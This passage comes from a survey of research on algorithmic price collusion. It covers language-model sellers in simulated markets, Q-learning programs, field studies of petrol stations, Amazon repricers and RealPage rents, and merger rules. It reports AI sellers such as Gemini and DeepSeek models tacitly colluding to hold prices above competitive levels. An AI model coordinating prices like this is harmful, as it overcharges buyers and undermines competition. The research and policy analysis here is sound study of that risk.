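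Buyers generally did better in the mixed markets. Lee measured consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, which averaged 0.72 across the seven mixed markets and 0.47 across the one-model markets. For comparison, it is 0.36 at the joint-monopoly price and 1.02 at the competitive price. Much of the gain comes from GPT, whose sellers charged far too much when they had only each other's prices to follow. Mixing made little difference to buyers among the other three models.

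In most runs, GPT sellers also kept prices from settling. Lee counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 periods. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. GPT sellers kept moving their prices slightly towards their rivals' prices, and the rivals kept responding. Among the runs without GPT, mixing models had almost no effect on stability, as 50 of 60 mixed runs settled, compared with 52 of 60 one-model runs.

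### The seller that raises the price

Gemini did more than any other model to keep prices high, but it earned the least of the three models that colluded on their own. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek an index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The order was the same in the market with all four models, except that Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

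This is the expected result of price leadership, and it continues because Gemini sellers rarely respond to being undercut once prices have settled. A firm using Gemini might switch to DeepSeek if it sees its DeepSeek rivals earning more. But if every firm switched, all the sellers would run DeepSeek, and the collusion index in such markets averaged just 0.24. Collusion that depends on a leader could therefore disappear as firms look for the most profitable model. Lee did not test markets with three sellers on one model and one on another, so it's unclear whether the first firm to switch would gain.

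Keppo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they paired their standard 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version. The average price was 1.775, or 21 percent above the competitive level, almost the same as the 22 percent for two standard models. But prices took 458 periods to settle, compared with 195 for two standard models.

Keppo and colleagues call the larger model the leader because it held a steady price near 1.82 while the smaller one experimented and gradually followed. Later in their example run, however, the smaller model settled near 1.80 and the larger one undercut it at 1.75. At those prices, the larger model earns 0.343 and the smaller one 0.300, so the smaller model ended up as the price leader, the less profitable position. The two models belong to the same family, so the experiment is better evidence about differences in size than about differences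 in training.

### A language model against a Q-learning seller

Keppo and colleagues also paired their language model with a Q-learning seller that had already trained against another Q-learning seller. The language model's opponent had stopped learning in one version and kept learning in the other. Prices didn't settle in any of the ten runs of either version. The lower of the two final prices averaged 2 percent above the competitive level in the first version and 8 percent above it in the second. The other seller charged at least as much, so the price index was at least 0.07 in the first version and at least 0.24 in the second.

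Keppo and colleagues say the language model failed to collude with the Q-learning seller because it signaled cooperation through stable prices, and the Q-learning seller could not interpret the signal. But Q-learning sellers from separate training runs also collude poorly with each other, as described earlier. The failure may therefore have occurred because the two sellers had not trained together, rather than because they were different kinds of program.

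The Q-learning sellers in Keppo and colleagues' experiment may also have been poorly trained. At the published rate, their random experimentation fades a thousand times faster than in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiment, so each seller sets only about 250 random prices in total, compared with about 250,000 in the earlier experiment. Unless the published rate is a misprint, the sellers had explored very little before they were paired with the language model. A better test would use well-trained sellers and include pairs of Q-learning sellers that had not trained against each other.

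### Models from different companies

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) paired sellers running Grok-4 Fast, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the three same-model pairs with the three mixed pairs. Each seller chose how much of two products to make and had lower costs for one of them. Sellers in such a market can collude by each leaving one product to the other. The researchers scored this division from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far it went beyond the one-shot Nash outcome.

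The mixed pairs scored between 2.93 and 3.60 and averaged 3.22, while the same-model pairs scored between 2.80 and 3.20 and averaged 2.98. With 15 runs per pair, the difference could be due to chance. Either way, the experiment gives no sign that using models from different companies prevents this kind of collusion.

Sellers' shared habits help them less in dividing a market than in agreeing on a price, because dividing a market requires them to act differently. *The Symmetry Trap* shows that learning agents that are identical at the start can fail to take different roles even when all of them would benefit. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, cost differences probably helped same-model pairs avoid this problem by making it obvious which product each seller should choose. If costs were equal, sellers running different models might divide the products more easily than sellers running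 the same one.

### When some of the sellers are people

In many markets, people will set some prices and software will set others. Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, studied markets of three firms that each chose a high or a low price. In some markets, a simple program set one firm's price. It chose the high price in the first period, and then chose it with a probability equal to the share of its rivals that had charged the high price in the previous period. The 309 participants played three games of at least 20 periods each, with new rivals in every game.

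Some participants knew only that there was a 50 percent chance of a program in their market. By their third game, firms chose the high price 51 percent of the time in markets with the program and 22 percent of the time in all-human markets. These figures cover periods 6 to 19 and include the program's own choices. When participants knew for certain whether a program was present, the rates were 38 percent with it and 28 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The program did not help in the first game, so people needed experience before it helped them collude.

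Again, the firm that did most to support the high price earned less than its rivals. If one rival charged the high price and the other the low price, the program still charged the high price half the time in the next period. When it did, it sold nothing if a rival undercut it. Normann and Sternberg conclude that no firm would want to be the first to adopt such a program, even though adopting it could raise profits for the whole market.

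Participants did not expect the program to cooperate. In the all-human markets, those who didn't know whether a program was present put the chance that one was at 58 percent on average, while those who had played with one put it at 46 percent. They seem to have taken cooperation as a sign that their rivals were people.

Werner found the opposite effect on prices from Normann and Sternberg when a Q-learning program replaced one of three people. After a price cut, Werner's program could return to the high price only once all three sellers had charged the low price together, while Normann and Sternberg's could return as soon as one rival charged the high price. Whether a program helps people collude therefore seems to depend on how easily they can get it to cooperate again.

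### How many defectors undo high prices

In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) analyze a mathematical model in which N sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make, at prices up to 1. The AI sellers keep the price high by threatening to retaliate. Then one firm lets a person set its price instead. Collina and colleagues assume that this person follows a *no-regret* strategy, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rivals.

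Suppose the firm that makes this change was earning the least. It was then earning at most 1/N per period. Because the original strategies were in equilibrium, it cannot earn more by switching. This limits how high its rivals' prices can be. If their lowest price were above some level p in more than 1/(Np) of periods, the defector could earn more than 1/N by always charging p. Adding up these limits over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the highest possible average market price:

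(1 + ln N)/N

One defector can limit the price to 85 percent of its highest level with two sellers, 60 percent with four and 33 percent with ten. Collina and colleagues prove a similar limit for any defector whose profit is no higher than the median. One defector can therefore do much more damage to collusion in a large market than in a market with two sellers.

If M sellers defect, the price cannot stay above about M/e^(M−1), whatever the remaining sellers do. This limit is about 0.74 for two defectors, 0.41 for three and 0.20 for four.

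A single defector may have little effect on the price, which can stay near 1 if the defector was the firm with the highest profit or if the AI sellers notice the defection and adopt new strategies. Sellers that adapt no longer have to punish the defector, so they can tolerate being undercut while the price stays high. Gemini's sellers did something similar when they didn't respond to DeepSeek's slightly lower prices. The theory therefore applies better to programs that carry out fixed threats than to the language models Lee tested.

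### What the number of sellers should count

The number of firms determines the competitive price and how much each firm gains by undercutting, whatever software the firms use. A firm's uncertainty about its rivals depends more on how many of them might change their prices independently. Rivals that run copies of the same program seem to add little uncertainty, since prices in Werner's experiment were nearly as high when a person faced two copies of a program as when they faced one.

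Lee's markets allow a rough test of whether the number of models matters, because every market had four firms and each model appeared equally often in the one-model, two-model and four-model groups. The average price was 2.08 with one model, 1.77 with two and 1.41 with four, and the average collusion index was 0.40, 0.36 and 0.02 respectively. This is only weak support for counting models as well as firms, because there was only one four-model combination and GPT's unusual behavior accounts for much of the fall in price.

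Counting model names is also not enough to show how many independent rivals a market has. The same model can behave differently in different markets. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 colluded far more in Lee's markets than in Lee and Park's. Two firms that use the same model with different prompts and data may behave less alike than two firms that use different models in similar ways. A competition authority could give each firm's pricing system the same simulated market history and compare the prices they set. Systems that nearly always respond alike should each count as less than one independent rival.

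Nobody seems to have tested this idea by changing only the entrant. An experimenter could start with three sellers running the same model and add a fourth that runs the same model in some trials and a different one in others. The number of firms and the incentive to undercut would be the same either way. If prices fell more when the entrant ran a different model, the experimenter would need to try several different models to rule out that the one chosen tends to charge less.

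## Evidence from real markets with pricing software

Researchers who study real markets usually have to infer from prices which sellers use pricing software. Algorithms now commonly set the prices of groceries, over-the-counter drugs and rental housing (Chen 2026, *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*), but economists have studied only a few such markets closely.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), covers German petrol stations, which could buy AI pricing software from about 2017. Since 2013, German law has required stations to report every price change in real time, so software can get rivals' prices almost immediately and researchers have a detailed record of them.

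There is no public list of the stations that bought the software, so in a 2021 version of the study, Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 30 percent of stations met this test, and more than half of the shifts came in the spring or summer of 2017, when the software became widely available.

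A simple comparison shows almost no effect of adoption on margins, but it could be misleading because an owner might, for example, buy the software when a new rival is already reducing the station's margin. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can make adoption cheaper, but it is unlikely to do so because of one station's local problems.

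The table shows the estimated changes, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors. Stations without the software earned a little over 8 cents per litre.

| Who adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The only station in a postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to +1.3 |
| A station with rivals in its postcode | +0.9 | +0.5 to +1.3 |
| One of two stations | −0.8 | −2.4 to +0.8 |
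| Both of two stations | +3.2 | +0.8 to +5.6 |
| Both, more than a year after adoption | +3.9 | +0.4 to +7.4 |

An increase of 3.2 cents is 38 percent of the usual margin. The published version, which also covers markets with three stations, again finds that margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote it, report that it used four signs of adoption instead of three and classified about 20 percent of stations as adopters. They put the increase at almost 40 percent when every station in a two- or three-station market adopted. Other accounts of the research give 28 or 30 percent. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the 2021 estimate, which ranges from about 10 to 66 percent because only about 100 markets had two adopters.

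Software could also raise margins by predicting demand better, without affecting competition. Assad and colleagues argue against this explanation because stations with no local rival did not gain significantly. That comparison is weak, since the estimated range for lone stations' gain includes the 0.9 cents gained by stations with rivals. Lone stations also earned no more than other stations before adopting, so many probably faced competition from just outside their postcode. Results were similar when the researchers defined each station's market as a one-kilometre circle instead of a postcode. The two-station markets provide better evidence, because a station that predicts demand better should gain even if its rival does not adopt.

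When both stations in a market had adopted pricing software, the chance that one would match the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. They did not become more likely to follow price increases. Part of this result follows from how adoption was identified, because quick responses to rivals were one of the signs used, but that does not explain why only the response to cuts changed.

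Margins took about a year to rise clearly. Assad and colleagues see the delay as evidence that the programs were learning to collude, since programs that had failed to learn to compete should have charged high prices from the start. The delay could also have a human cause, such as owners gradually giving the software more freedom.

The study compares adopters with non-adopters and does not show how the effect of full adoption changes between two stations and four or five. But if margins rise only when every station in a market adopts, extra stations protect buyers by making full adoption less likely. For example, if 30 percent of stations adopt, independently of each other, every station would have the software in 9 percent of two-station markets, 2.7 percent of three-station markets and 0.8 percent of four-station markets. This protection would disappear once nearly all stations had adopted.

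The other large unknown is how often competing sellers use software from the same supplier. Harrington (2024) reports that German stations widely adopted a product from one company, a2i Systems. Two stations with the same supplier might be getting pricing advice from the same source, while two with different suppliers would be closer to the independent sellers in the experiments. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to find out which is more common.

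The German data can't show what would happen if stations could not see each other's prices, because the reporting rule applied throughout. Under a newer rule, in force since April 2026, stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026), from the research institute ZEW, finds that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents per litre after the change, while diesel margins did not change significantly. A station that cuts its price in the afternoon can't reverse the cut until the next day, which could discourage cuts whether a person or a program sets the price. The rule took effect during an energy crisis, so some of the increase may have other causes.

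### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

Prices can also rise because one seller reacts faster than another. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) studied allergy medicines at five large US online retailers: Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens. A 2021 version of the paper describes 3.6 million hourly prices from April 2018 to October 2019. Two of the retailers, which the study does not identify individually, could change prices within an hour. One changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday.

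For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the two weekly retailers charged about 30 percent more. The fast retailers also reacted to the slow ones. In the three days after a weekly retailer changed a price, the fastest retailer changed its price for the same product 13 percent more often than usual, and the other fast retailer did so 34 percent more often.

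Brown and MacKay's explanation resembles the price leadership described earlier. A retailer that can change its price only on Sundays knows that a faster rival will undercut it during the week. Cutting its price would therefore win few customers, so it becomes the leader and charges more. In their model, fitted to these retailers, prices are 5 percent higher and profits 10 percent higher than if all five set prices at the same time.

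The 5 percent figure comes from a simulation and depends on the model's assumptions about how shoppers choose between retailers. The price differences between retailers are measured directly, but they could have other causes. For instance, the slower retailers may have more loyal customers and would then charge more regardless of their software.

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) shows in a theoretical model that a fast seller committed to a pricing rule can push prices above the competitive level by itself. This holds even if its rival cares only about current profit, which would rule out ordinary collusion.

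*Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the US Federal Trade Commission's allegation that Amazon deliberately got other stores to raise their prices. The commission says an Amazon program called Project Nessie predicted whether competitors would follow a price increase, raised the price if they probably would, and kept it there if they did. This allegedly earned Amazon more than a billion dollars in extra profit. In September 2024 a judge allowed the claim to proceed, which means only that the alleged conduct could be unlawful if proved.

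Nessie's competitors did not need sophisticated software. Schwartz points out that many online sellers use rules that copy a competitor's price, within a minimum and a maximum. Such rules can drive prices far too high. On Amazon, one bookseller's program set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 percent, so a book that started at $50 would pass $24 million after about 55 rounds. The price of a book about flies did reach nearly $24 million.

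### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

Most repricing programs on Amazon are designed to undercut other sellers. Amazon groups all offers for the same product on one page, and most purchases go to the offer in a featured box. The cheapest seller usually gets the box, so a price cut of a cent or two can win most of the sales.

In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that sellers that started using a repricing tool cut their prices by 16.9 percent, and that prices in their markets fell by 9.7 percent. This suggests that the software at first made these markets more competitive. However, some sellers may have turned to the tool when they already wanted to cut prices, perhaps to clear old stock.

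Repricing companies then introduced *resetting* programs as a way out of price wars. Such a program undercuts rivals until the price reaches a minimum chosen by the seller, then raises it sharply to encourage rivals to raise theirs. When a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent. A rise of that size would almost exactly reverse the 9.7 percent fall associated with the first wave of software. The two estimates come from different groups of products, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that resetting can undo buyers' earlier gains.

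Amazon and an independent seller offered the same running shoes on the same page, and each responded to the other within about four minutes. Their prices drifted down by a few cents and jumped back up roughly every 100 minutes, but the independent seller still had a profit margin of 35 percent. Textbook competition between two sellers of identical shoes would leave almost no margin.

These programs don't learn, and their rules are far simpler than a trained Q-table. They still make undercutting unattractive, because a rival loses the benefit of a price cut within minutes. A reset is riskier, because the seller that raises its price first loses sales until the others follow. That risk should grow with the number of rivals, which fits the limit of six. However, Musolff found that cycling prices were still rare.

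In *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, Hanspach, Sapi and Wieting followed around 2,800 popular products on Bol.com, a large Dutch and Belgian marketplace, for just over two months. They inferred from price movements which sellers used algorithms. Algorithmic sellers sometimes raised the price of the featured offer and sometimes lowered it. Prices were especially high when two algorithms competed and there were few other sellers. One would expect this pattern from collusion, but it could also arise because sellers prefer to automate products that already have high margins.

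How easily buyers can compare products may also matter. In Amazon data, *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that greater use of algorithms is associated with higher prices where shoppers can compare products easily, but with lower prices where searching is hard. The study treats a seller as algorithmic if its prices closely track those of competitors. Sellers who set prices by hand could also fit this definition if they share a supplier, because their prices could move together whenever the supplier changed its own.

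### Landlords with a shared adviser

Amazon sellers can all see one another's posted prices but do not appear to pool confidential data, according to a commentary on repricing companies in The Sling, a competition policy outlet. However, The Sling also notes that some of these companies advertise their ability to avoid price wars.

According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, software from the US company RealPage collected detailed, nearly real-time information on rents and occupancy from its users and other non-public sources, then used it to recommend rents to competing landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, calling this an "unlawful scheme to decrease competition among landlords".

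In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' non-public data when it recommends a current rent. It would allow RealPage to train its models on such data only if it is at least a year old. Landlords can still see one another's advertised rents, so a program that follows public listings, as Amazon repricers do, would remain possible.

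A shared pricing adviser matters most in markets with many sellers. In the textbook market with identical goods, 100 independent sellers would need a discount factor of at least 0.99 to collude, and each would have to trust the other 99. An adviser that recommends prices to many of them, like a shared model, removes much of the doubt about whether the others will cooperate. The temptation to undercut remains unless sellers, such as landlords, follow the advice without checking whether a lower price would earn more.

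A company that sells pricing software may not want its clients to collude. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite Harrington's objection that such a company profits from the difference between what a firm earns with its software and without it. High rents across a city also help landlords that have not bought the software, so software that raised rents citywide might be harder to sell.

In Calder-Wang and Kim's study of rents, algorithms priced about 34 percent of the apartments, according to Schwartz. Calder-Wang and Kim found that buildings with the software raised rents more in good times and lowered them more in bad times, which could simply be better pricing. But their model of the market also pointed to coordination, which they estimated added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated the cost at $70 a month. Both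 figures depend on a model of what landlords would have charged without coordination, and the choice of model can change the estimate substantially.

### How merger reviews count sellers

Competition authorities cannot easily punish tacit collusion, but they can block mergers that make it more likely. Under the 2023 merger guidelines, US authorities measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the results, and they consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800 points. A market with six equal sellers scores 1,667. If two of them merge, the score rises to 2,222, and the authorities presume that the merger harms competition.

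The guidelines also cover how well firms can observe each other, and they list pricing algorithms among the tools that can make a market easier to observe. Another warning sign is the loss of a *maverick*, a firm that has disrupted coordination in the past. The EU's 2004 guidelines, which the European Commission began to revise in 2025, also treat coordination as easier among a few firms than among many. Their other criteria are whether firms could detect and punish a departure from the common price, and whether customers or outside competitors could undermine the result.

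These tests cover two of the conditions that matter in experiments, the number of sellers and their information about prices. But the concentration score does not depend on the software sellers use. Five equal sellers score 2,000 whether they use five pricing systems or one. A merger between two of them would raise the score to 2,800, but handing their pricing to the same adviser would not change it. Sharing an adviser can reduce the number of independent decisions in a similar way to a merger, though the two are not equivalent.

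If margins rise only when every station uses pricing software, as the German results suggest, the last station that sets its prices by hand may be keeping the others competitive. If a chain that uses software bought that station, margins could rise even if the seller is small. In Brown and MacKay's simulations, mergers raised prices more when the retailers repriced at different speeds, which gives authorities another reason to ask about pricing software when they review a merger.

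### Language-model sellers outside the laboratory

Almost no published evidence exists on how language-model sellers compete in real markets. No published study seems to have measured how the generative AI pricing tools at companies such as Delta and Xianyu affect competitors' prices. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office, with real products and customers. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some items below cost. It had no rival shop, so the experiment could not show whether two such sellers would collude.

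It would be hard to fill this gap with the method Assad and colleagues used, because a sudden change in how often a seller reprices might show that it has bought software, but not whether a language model chooses the prices. In Lee's experiment, Claude and Gemini sellers each tended to open at a particular price, so researchers could look for similar patterns among sellers listing new products. Records from the sellers or their software suppliers would be far more reliable, and a competition authority could require firms to provide them.
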